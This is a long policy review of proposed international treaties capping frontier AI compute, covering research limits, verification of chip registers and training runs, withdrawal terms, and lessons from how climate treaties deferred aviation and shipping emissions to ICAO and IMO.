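The most serious technical objection to any fixed limit on compute is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10^22 FLOP would be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. Someone with 16 H100s could then train that model in two weeks instead of the four years it would take now. If the treaty tightened only its hardware rule, it would have to cut the limit a hundredfold, from 16 chips to about a sixth of a chip, to keep the same protection.

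The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Each member would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers and punish violations. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

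Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They worry more about a sudden discovery than about the steady trend. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. Somebody might also find an approach that hardly needs specialised chips, which would make compute limits largely irrelevant.

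It is doubtful that governments could enforce such a ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and think states could keep track of many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and people can come up with better algorithms without using facilities visible to satellites. Their best precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. US courts never settled whether applying that rule to private citizens is constitutional. Much of the relevant AI knowledge is also already public or held by private companies.

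The other designs avoid this problem mainly by accepting more of the risk. Belfield says his institutions would make much less sense if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training over many sites. Most proposals in the review by Scholefield and colleagues rely on revising the threshold, and Heim and Koessler, cited in the review, suggest doing so as often as every couple of months. Frequent revision helps until the clusters become too small for inspectors to find, after which lowering the threshold has little effect.

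### Compute used after training

Developers can also improve a model after its main training. The draft covers some of these improvements by defining training as any process that changes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Inference does not change the parameters, so a company could still let an existing model reason for longer or run thousands of copies at once.

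Scher and colleagues reply that a treaty should come into force before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, so that it could leave inference mostly alone. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not obviously do enough AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. By the time a later treaty came into force, models might be able to, and by their argument the treaty would then have to control inference too. This would be much more invasive, because inspectors would need to know what people were using a model for. The draft puts most chips under supervision, which gives the technical body a starting point. The body could, for instance, limit the speed of connections between chips so that they can run models but cannot easily train them. Inspectors would still have to tell the two uses apart, and the draft's commentary describes the methods for verifying this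 as immature.

### What people would give up

Most current uses of AI would continue. Companies could run existing models, sell access to them and own the chips, as long as large clusters stayed in monitored facilities. The technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considered safe, even if they used more than 10^24 FLOP, but either council member could veto an exemption. The limits would also apply to intelligence agencies and armed forces, though inspections of them would be less intrusive.

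Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful abilities, because some models would never be trained, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The survey shows that the concern is widespread among specialists, but there is no record of similar events to check their estimates against.

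The 10% argument also leaves out how much the treaty would reduce the risk, after allowing for secret projects and for attacks on data centres that might start a war. The draft's commentary gives no figure for this reduction and acknowledges that the treaty's success is hard to predict. A government could accept the 10% figure and still prefer audits, which would sacrifice less if most models turned out to be safe. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody yet knows how to tell which models are safe.

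### When the limits should end

The draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a years-long record of making AI systems reliably do what people intend and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop advanced AI. They leave the exact conditions open.

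A state could withdraw earlier on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, a formula from arms-control treaties. During those months it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. After it left, the other members could still use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that expected to need to withdraw might therefore decide not to join.

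*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews eight existing agreements, mostly on weapons and the environment, and finds none that defines when its purpose has been achieved. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave. For AI, Finke considers conditions under which states would raise a compute cap in steps until it no longer limits anyone. He grades each type of condition by whether meeting it means the risk has really fallen, how easily members could verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and what precedents it has.

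| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
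| A joint AI project for the whole world | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions that members set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers research on AI safety and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment. It gets the only high grade for accuracy but is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and nobody succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

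Counting incidents is easier but gives states less information. One database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could raise the count by causing more incidents. A year with few incidents involving today's models would also be weak evidence about more capable ones.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Trump's recent remark that AI is "almost completely good" suggests that the US government, whose participation is essential, does not. By Finke's reasoning, less worried governments would care more about the other three criteria, which favours a fixed time limit and an easy exit.

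He recommends a five-year agreement with the limits in force from the start. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would need to agree on these conditions. If they could not, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. This deferral is unusual because the states would set the restrictions themselves and leave only the question of when to loosen them to another body.

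A treaty that expires unless extended favours states that want the limits to end, because they could reject every proposal, refuse the extension and wait. The draft by Scher and colleagues favours states that want to keep the limits, since it lasts indefinitely and either the United States or China could block any relaxation. States would probably negotiate over which of these rules to adopt as hard as over the compute limit itself.

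The two proposals also differ on how much notice a member must give before withdrawing. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips to match the members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which would let members respond in time. With 12 months' notice, the outsider could be ahead for eight months. Scher and colleagues would use sanctions or force against the outsider, and they want withdrawal to be slow. The right notice period therefore depends on whether the members could stop an outsider. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could plausibly build frontier AI. He cites two treaty withdrawals, the United States' from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and North Korea's from the NPT in 2003, though many governments do not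 recognise North Korea's.

### Concentration of power

A treaty that gathers the world's AI chips into supervised buildings and keeps lists of researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they argue, a private company might build superintelligence that obeys its owners, which could give one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

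This is a reasonable answer to the fear of powerful companies, but it is less convincing about powerful governments because the draft gives two of them control over rules that bind everyone else. Trager and colleagues would put states with and without frontier AI on their organisation's board, along with technical experts and civil society groups. That is fairer, but a larger board would probably take longer to change a threshold.

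Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together in a public-private partnership, which he considers more legitimate and secure than leaving it to large companies or single states. China would have reason to see the partnership as an alliance against it, at least until the partners reached agreements with adversaries, which Belfield leaves to the partnership's last phase. Finke warns that even a fully global project could become powerful compared with any one member, and doubts that many states would want to create one.

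### Political will

None of the four designs has the support it would need. Scher and colleagues say so about their own, and MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, argues that many policies seem impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. That is true of some policies, but it gives no reason to expect it of a compute treaty. A stronger argument for preparing a text now is that negotiators in a crisis would have little time to decide how many chips to exempt. Waiting also makes the treaty harder to enforce, because more chips spread around the world and governments may build secret data centres.

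According to the paper, states are unlikely to adopt the whole draft at once. It describes a path that begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Secure communication channels, limited disclosures and joint tests of verification would come next, before any binding cap. Trager and colleagues would also let a small group of countries begin and others join later. Their scheme could start without both Washington and Beijing, though it would then leave out much of the world's frontier AI.

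In September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents that resembles an item in the second stage of this path. That stage also includes confidential yearly reports on the most consequential AI systems and the locations and capacities of their data centres, as well as advance notice of major training runs. Neither government is known to have agreed to the reports or the advance notice.

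## How would states report their compute and check each other's reports?

A state that joined a compute treaty would declare the AI chips it already has, record new ones as they arrive and report large training runs in advance. Other members would then check those reports. Some reporting already happens under existing laws. For example, developers notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Checking is much less developed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to confirm them.

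### A report from start to finish

States would start by counting their existing chips. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each member would have 120 days to send the treaty's technical body a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, the connections between them and, where available, their serial numbers. Smaller clusters would stay off the register, much as nuclear safeguards let states exempt small quantities of material.

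The draft's commentary also describes a staged option, in which members would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those above 10,000 within the next thirty, and smaller ones later. Inspectors would begin with the sites that are easiest to find, but a state that wanted to hide chips would have more time to do so.

After the first count, members would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could check each update with a simple sum:

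opening stock + chips received − chips sent away − chips destroyed = closing stock

Suppose a country starts a quarter with 400,000 chips, receives 90,000, ships out 20,000 and destroys 10,000. Inspectors should find 460,000. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation with uranium and plutonium, where small measurement errors always leave some doubt. Chips can be counted exactly, so the state would have to explain every missing one. But if the opening figure leaves out 50,000 chips, every later total can balance and still omit them.

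New chips are easier to follow because so few factories make them. Under the draft, inspectors would track each chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to the declared site where its owner installs it. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. These notices matter because the 90 days between counts are long enough for an illegal training run on a few hundred chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

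A register of owners doesn't show who is using the chips, because many AI developers rent them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes one solution. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would check that they had done so before giving them access. The check would work less well for companies that own their data centres, because they would be checking themselves.

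Renting also makes it unclear which state should report. If a Chinese company trains a model on chips in Malaysia, both countries might report the run, or neither might. Climate reporting has a similar problem with fuel for international flights and ships, which countries list outside their national totals. A compute treaty could avoid this by requiring the country where the chips are to report the run and name the customer.

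The report on the training run itself would come before the run starts. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could read the code and data under supervision but could not take copies away. The technical body would approve in advance some small changes the developer might need to make during the run. It could also ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

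### How two honest reports can differ

The compute figure in a report depends on what the developer counts. Suppose two companies train identical models in the same way. Each model has 100 billion active parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens, so the usual formula (six operations per parameter per token) gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training.

Some of those tokens are synthetic. To produce them, each company had an older model with 200 billion active parameters write 3 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this used another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each company also trained two specialist models, one for mathematics and one for programming, and trained the final model on their answers.

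| Work that contributed to the final model | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Writing synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Training the two specialist models | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Total | 11.0 × 10^24 |

The first company reports only its pre-training compute, 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The second reports all its compute, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Both companies are honest, but only the second's figure exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

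The EU has tried to settle some of this with guidelines that count pre-training, synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work that makes a model more capable, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In the example, the first three items come to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so whether the model crosses the threshold depends on whether the specialist models count. Estimates must also be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A true figure 30% above 8.5 × 10^24 would cross the threshold too.

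Specialist models cause a further problem if they help to train several later models. A limit on each model's compute should count the specialists' 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in full toward each later model, because each benefits from all of it, but a cap on a country's total compute should count it once, because the computation was run only once. A treaty with both limits would therefore need two sets of accounts.

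Numerical precision can also change the figure. If the companies did their pre-training with 8-bit numbers, it might count as only 3 × 10^24 FLOP under a treaty without the rule on number formats that Scher and colleagues include in their draft.

An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines covers two methods of measuring compute, one based on the model's design and one based on the hardware. The hardware method depends on the chips' utilisation, the share of their maximum speed that they actually achieve. If the chips in the example ran at 40% utilisation, an inspector who knew everything except that percentage could conclude only that pre-training took at most 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Reports should therefore include the measured utilisation and the evidence for it.

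*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that ambiguities like these create loopholes, and proposes seven principles to close them. One aim is to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. If safety work counted towards a limit, for example, a company close to that limit would have a reason to do less of it. A study written for the EU, *Training compute thresholds*, also finds that complex model designs make compute harder to estimate, and discusses the need for standard methods. Without a common standard, inspectors could spend much of their time on unintentional discrepancies.

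### Checking a declared training run

Once the rules for counting are clear, inspectors have to establish that the declared training run happened as described. One method is to repeat small parts of it. The developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks some of these intervals, trains from the earlier copy of the parameters on the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the later copy.

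Inspectors could check a run by repeating only part of it. If a developer divides a run into 100 parts and gives false records for ten of them, an inspector who repeats 20 randomly chosen parts has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of those ten. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, repeating 20 parts would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about six days on 1,000 H100s at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1. Researchers have not yet developed a provably secure and efficient version of this method, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

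Repeating a declared run doesn't show what else the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, describes a method in which the data centre logs everything its chips do and inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can. The operator then has to show that the unconfirmed hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

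Inspectors need a very complete log to check a site's report. A site with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 95% of them, 720,000 remain, which at Meta's speed is enough for about 10^24 FLOP. Under the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues, the site would still have had enough time for an illegal run. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, the unconfirmed hours would take almost ten months to add up to a violation. A stricter limit is therefore harder to check, though it may be safer if everyone obeys it.

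### Which checks are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on compute. It finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least ready, including chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware. Cloud records, power monitoring and physical inspections are usable now.

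The table groups the main kinds of check. Few studies estimate what they cost, so most of the entries on cost and intrusiveness are rough judgements based on how each check works.

| Check | Readiness | Cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Usable now | Low, since providers already keep them for billing | Moderate: they show who used how much compute |
| Power meters and satellite images | Usable now for large sites | Low where meters exist | Low |
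| Inspectors and cameras on site | Usable now | High, because of the staff required | High |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Low | High for the people involved |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | Needs engineering work | Under $1 million over several years for one software method | Low: they can show only a general location |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Needs research | A data centre that both sides trust | High, unless technology protects the code and data |
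| Devices attached to existing chips | Needs research; one design might take under two years | New equipment at every site | Moderate |
| Functions built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | New chip designs, and replacing old chips | Low for visits, high for control over the chip |

Most of the checks that states could use soonest require a high degree of access. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they survey still need years of research, but that physical inspections can often substitute for them. According to MIRI's 2026 summary of the survey, visits to count chips and install cameras could begin almost immediately. An early treaty would therefore depend on governments letting foreign inspectors into their data centres, the step many of them would be most reluctant to take.

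Automatic monitoring would be less intrusive, but its accuracy is uncertain. One classifier identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. At that rate it would mislabel about 500 of every 10,000 jobs. The test took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically measured how well such classifiers work when an operator tries to mislead them.

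Experts disagree widely about how feasible it is to build checks into hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, including production at scale, to a judgment that it can't be done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering would cost most companies more than compliance and a state that tampered would leave evidence for inspectors to find. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way, to detect entry rather than prevent it.

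Export controls might provide an early trial of verification methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that methods for checking where exported chips are and who uses them could later support an international agreement. It describes remote video inspections as relatively established and audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as new. A successful trial would show that the equipment works, but it would be weaker evidence of whether the United States would accept the same checks on its own data centres.

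### Whether a compute limit is verifiable at all

The most optimistic of the large studies is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a team led from Oxford. They conclude that many AI agreements can be verified without speculative technology, though some would need large investments in equipment. They expect detailed rules for mobile AI devices, especially weapons, to be very hard to verify for technical and political reasons. They also conclude that research and policy work done now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a threat to members' secrets.

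They try to make these conclusions robust by making four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to spread large training runs over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to watch small data centres too. They also assume that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work in detail.

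What states could verify under a compute treaty depends on when they want it to start. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. In their judgment, states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One way to make those rules verifiable would be to install purpose-built monitoring equipment in data centres and build a separate data centre that all sides had checked.

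Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, are also fairly hopeful. They propose six layers of checks, each meant to provide meaningful evidence without the others:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
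- national intelligence

The last three layers could start with relatively little preparation, but how well they worked would depend on people's loyalty and on how many people knew about a violation. The other three would need much more research to be reliable. Using several layers would help, because a state would have to deceive all of them.

These studies agree partly because their authorship overlaps. Aaron Scher co-wrote the MIRI survey, the draft treaty and the Oxford report, while Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford and RAND reports. The RAND paper had not been formally peer reviewed. The studies' shared view that a few years of hard work would be enough is an informed forecast that no government has tested on a working frontier data centre.

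### Correct declarations and complete ones

Even perfect checks on declared chips would miss chips that a state never declared. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, which had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared nuclear material to the IAEA. Iraq's figures for that material were broadly correct, and IAEA inspectors, who visited regularly, found no sign that any was missing. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that the IAEA had been inspecting.

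In 1997 the IAEA's board responded by approving the Model Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. States that accept it must declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, certain research, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit places beyond the usual ones, normally with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples from surfaces, soil or water. The IAEA concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For most other countries, it vouches only for the material they have declared.

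A compute treaty could borrow much of this. For instance, members could declare their purchases of chipmaking machines and advanced memory, and let inspectors compare them with the number of chips on the register. But inspectors would lack an important tool, because chips leave no equivalent of the tiny particles from uranium enrichment that a laboratory can identify years later.

Baker and colleagues make the same distinction between declared and undeclared compute. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask which part of a treaty's enforcement would fail first as the compute needed for a violation fell. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The first task gets the most attention in the eight proposals they compare. They expect the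 search for undeclared chips to fail first because the other two tasks have a last resort. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can stop the few factories that make the chips.

To estimate how many chips might stay undeclared, Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the 3.4 million too, leaving perhaps a million untraced. A million H100s in one place could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in little more than a day. Most of the untraced chips are probably spread among many small and harmless owners, but states that relied on a treaty's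 register would need to know that.

It is much harder to say which buildings the chips are in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, built from public sources, covers only 15% of the total. Satellite images quite reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, a classifier found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better, but would not rule out a state hiding a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

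These figures make the 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues look very ambitious. Satellites can reliably find sites about 600 times that size. To find smaller sites, inspectors would have to rely mainly on sales records, whistleblowers and national authorities, who might be helping to hide the chips. A treaty could set its limit at a level that outsiders can check, but better algorithms would weaken that limit every year.

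### Protecting secrets

Governments and companies have good reasons to keep inspectors out. An AI company's code, data and model parameters are extremely valuable, and a thief can copy them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would worry that even the size or location of their clusters would reveal something about their plans.

Most proposals would let inspectors learn whether a rule was kept without seeing the secrets. Some recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area that even the chip's owner can't read. A developer could put its model there and an inspector could add a test, and both would learn only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this already works for some purposes but is unlikely to withstand attacks by every state. The versions that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews also don't support jobs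 that run on several chips, so they can't be used for frontier training.

Inspectors could instead monitor chips without access to the computation, using sealed meters to record how much power the chips use and how much data passes between them, but not what the data mean. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, using equipment that doesn't depend on a processor both sides trust. The recordings would serve as evidence for later checks on declared work, but they wouldn't help inspectors find clusters that a state had failed to declare.

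When inspectors do need to handle the secrets, they could work in a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. This would suit checks that repeat parts of a training run. But governments would have to trust the building and every chip in it, and the United States and China have little experience of building anything so sensitive together.

Older arms treaties relied on simpler compromises. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could not enter certain former missile factories, but at the gates they could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The less intrusive inspections that Scher and colleagues propose for sensitive data centres could similarly rely more on automatic monitoring. However, gate checks worked for missiles because they are large and have to leave by the gate, and such checks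 would miss a trained model sent out over a network cable.

Some objections would remain even with better technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that some proposed hardware could slow down or disable chips remotely. Countries that import their chips may see this as giving the exporter, usually the United States, power over their economies. The IAEA, by comparison, cannot switch off a member's reactors. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any remote slowdown or shutdown of chips.

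A complete register would also show other members where a country's most important data centres are. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows attacks on data centres as a last resort, the register would also be a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk in 1991, when they agreed to exchange the coordinates of their strategic weapons under START I, but they kept that part of the agreement classified. A compute treaty could likewise restrict the exact locations to a few inspectors and publish only national totals. Smaller members would then be unable to check the register themselves and would have to trust those inspectors.

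## What happened when the climate treaties left aviation and shipping to other bodies?

Negotiators of a compute treaty could leave parts of it to other bodies, as climate negotiators did. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for developed countries, left emissions from international flights and shipping to two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Nearly thirty years later, neither agency has set a binding limit on its industry's total emissions. The deferral may not be the reason, since the governments that held up action in the agencies might have held it up in the climate talks as well.

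### Whose emissions are they?

A power station's emissions clearly belong to the country it stands in, but a ship's are harder to assign. Suppose a Greek company owns a ship, registers it in Liberia, refuels it in Singapore and uses it to carry Chinese goods to the Netherlands. Governments could assign its emissions to any of these five countries. They could assign a flight's emissions to the country of departure or arrival, the countries it flies over, the airline's home country, the country where the aircraft is registered or the passengers' countries of nationality. States have never agreed on a formula, and every option would hurt some of them. Counting fuel where companies buy it would penalise hubs such as Singapore, while counting ships by flag would burden Liberia and Panama with the emissions of mostly foreign-owned fleets.

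Kyoto's negotiators kept emissions from international aviation and shipping out of the national targets and dealt with them in Article 2.2. It obliges developed countries to "pursue limitation or reduction" of greenhouse gases from aviation and marine bunker fuels (fuel sold for international journeys), "working through" ICAO and IMO. The article sets no amount or date, has no fallback if the agencies do nothing, and places no duty on developing countries. Dehon, a barrister advising the campaign group Transport & Environment, writes in *Inclusion of emissions from international aviation and shipping in Nationally Determined Contributions* that lawyers generally accept that the article gave the agencies no exclusive authority. Any government could therefore have regulated these fuels itself.

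Countries still report emissions from international aviation and shipping outside their national totals, based on the fuel sold at their ports and airports. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes at home and sells fuel for international flights and voyages that produces another 20 million. If its domestic emissions fall by 10 million tonnes while emissions from that fuel rise by 10 million, its official total drops from 100 to 90 million, but the combined emissions are still 120 million. Bruegel's *The struggle to cut emissions from international aviation and shipping* calls this accounting a fundamental obstacle because it gives governments less reason to clean up the two industries.

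### What the Paris Agreement's silence means

The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced Kyoto's targets with pledges that each country sets for itself, and it doesn't mention international aviation or shipping. Lawyers disagree about whether the pledges must cover them.

Dehon argues that states must include emissions from international aviation and shipping in their Paris Agreement targets. The agreement mainly aims to limit global warming, and a tonne of CO2 warms the planet equally wherever a ship or plane releases it. The agreement also asks developed countries for "economy-wide" targets, and international transport is part of their economies. Negotiators considered and then deleted a clause that would again have told states to work through ICAO and IMO, so in Dehon's view states can't claim that the Kyoto arrangement still applies. She considers the parties' 2018 reporting rule, which again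 keeps emissions from fuel used in international transport out of national totals, a mistake that they should correct.

On the other reading, each government decides for itself whether to include these emissions in its pledge. The agreement has no provisions for any particular industry, so the lack of any for aviation and shipping proves little. Bruegel says governments have no obligation to include clear plans for these emissions in their pledges, and Rayner (2021), in *Taking the slow route to decarbonisation*, likewise treats including shipping as optional. The deleted clause doesn't settle the matter either, because it would also have encouraged states to work out how to bring these fuels into their long-term climate strategies, and its deletion could show that they didn't want to.

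The second reading fits what states have done since. The EU's 2030 pledge covers flights leaving its territory, but other parties have left international aviation out of theirs. The 2018 reporting rule is also hard to dismiss as a mistake, because later agreements between the parties help determine what a treaty means. Dehon's reading may be better climate policy, but no government has had to follow it.

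### Emissions since 1990

International aviation and shipping together emitted about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2018, over 90% more than in 1990, according to figures Dehon cites. Rayner puts the growth by 2010 at around 80%, so most of the increase seems to have come before either agency adopted a binding climate rule. The two estimates come from different datasets, and the slower growth after 2010 doesn't show that the later rules worked.

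Emissions from aviation grew by nearly 130% over two decades, and those from shipping by 32%, according to a European Parliament page cited by Dehon. In 2022, when airlines were still recovering from the pandemic, international aviation emitted 436 million tonnes and international shipping 706 million, according to Bruegel. Together they produced about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Aircraft also warm the climate through soot and cloud trails, possibly by more than through their CO2, but ICAO's climate measures don't cover these effects.

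### ICAO: from no rule to an offset

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, aims at the safe and orderly growth of civil aviation and doesn't mention the environment. In the 1990s ICAO's members questioned how much aviation contributed to climate change and wanted more complete information before acting. But their Assembly had a policy of taking the lead on aviation's environmental rules so that other organisations would not. It opposed measures by individual governments and recommended that states exempt international aviation fuel from tax. Almost twelve years after Kyoto, neither ICAO nor IMO had agreed any binding measure to control emissions, according to Transport & Environment's *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol*.

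In 2010 the ICAO Assembly adopted the goals of improving fuel efficiency by 2% a year and keeping net emissions from growing after 2020. It called them aspirational and stressed that they placed no specific obligations on any state.

The EU had meanwhile decided on its own to extend its carbon market to every flight into or out of its airports. Companies in that market must hold an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit, so an American airline flying from New York to Paris would have needed allowances. The United States and other countries objected, and critics questioned whether the EU could lawfully regulate foreign flights this way. The European Commission has estimated that its carbon market adds less than 1% to the price of a ticket, so the dispute was probably more about who had the right to make the rules than about the cost.

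In 2012 the EU gave way and suspended the requirement for flights to and from other countries, citing ICAO's progress towards a worldwide scheme. It kept the requirement for flights within Europe. Much of ICAO's progress was a response to the EU's law, and Rayner also credits the EU with prompting the airline industry to make its own climate commitments. The threat of regional rules seems to have done more than Article 2.2 to make ICAO act, though the EU had to give up most of its scheme in return.

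ICAO produced two measures in 2016. One was a CO2 standard for aircraft, which has applied to new designs since 2020 and will apply to all newly built aircraft from 2028. American and Canadian agencies concluded that it followed existing technology and would not reduce emissions. The other was CORSIA, under which airlines pay for emission reductions elsewhere to make up for their own growth. Participation is voluntary until 2027. In 2022, ICAO's members added a goal of net-zero emissions by 2050, but Bruegel notes that it has no intermediate targets and isn't binding.

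### IMO: from efficiency rules to a carbon price

IMO moved somewhat faster. In 2011 its members amended MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, to require new ships to emit less CO2 for each unit of transport work. Designers and owners can choose how to meet the standard, which tightens in steps and requires ships built after 2025 to be 30% more efficient. Existing ships only had to carry an energy-saving plan, and the rules didn't require anyone to follow it. Ships last for decades, so the world fleet improves slowly. Rayner cites an expected efficiency gain of only about 1% a year.

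The targets came later and were voluntary. In 2018 IMO's members agreed to halve shipping's emissions from 2008 levels by 2050. In 2023 they raised the target to net zero by or around 2050, with cuts of at least 20% by 2030 and 70% by 2040. They needed another amendment to MARPOL to make these targets enforceable.

The draft Net-Zero Framework would combine a fuel standard with a charge. The standard would set two limits, one stricter than the other, on the greenhouse gases from each unit of energy a ship uses, and both would tighten between 2028 and 2035. A ship that exceeded a limit would buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on which limits it had exceeded, while an especially clean ship could earn surplus units and sell them. The money from remedial units would go to a fund whose uses would include helping developing countries clean up their shipping. The rules would cover ships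 above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of the industry's emissions.

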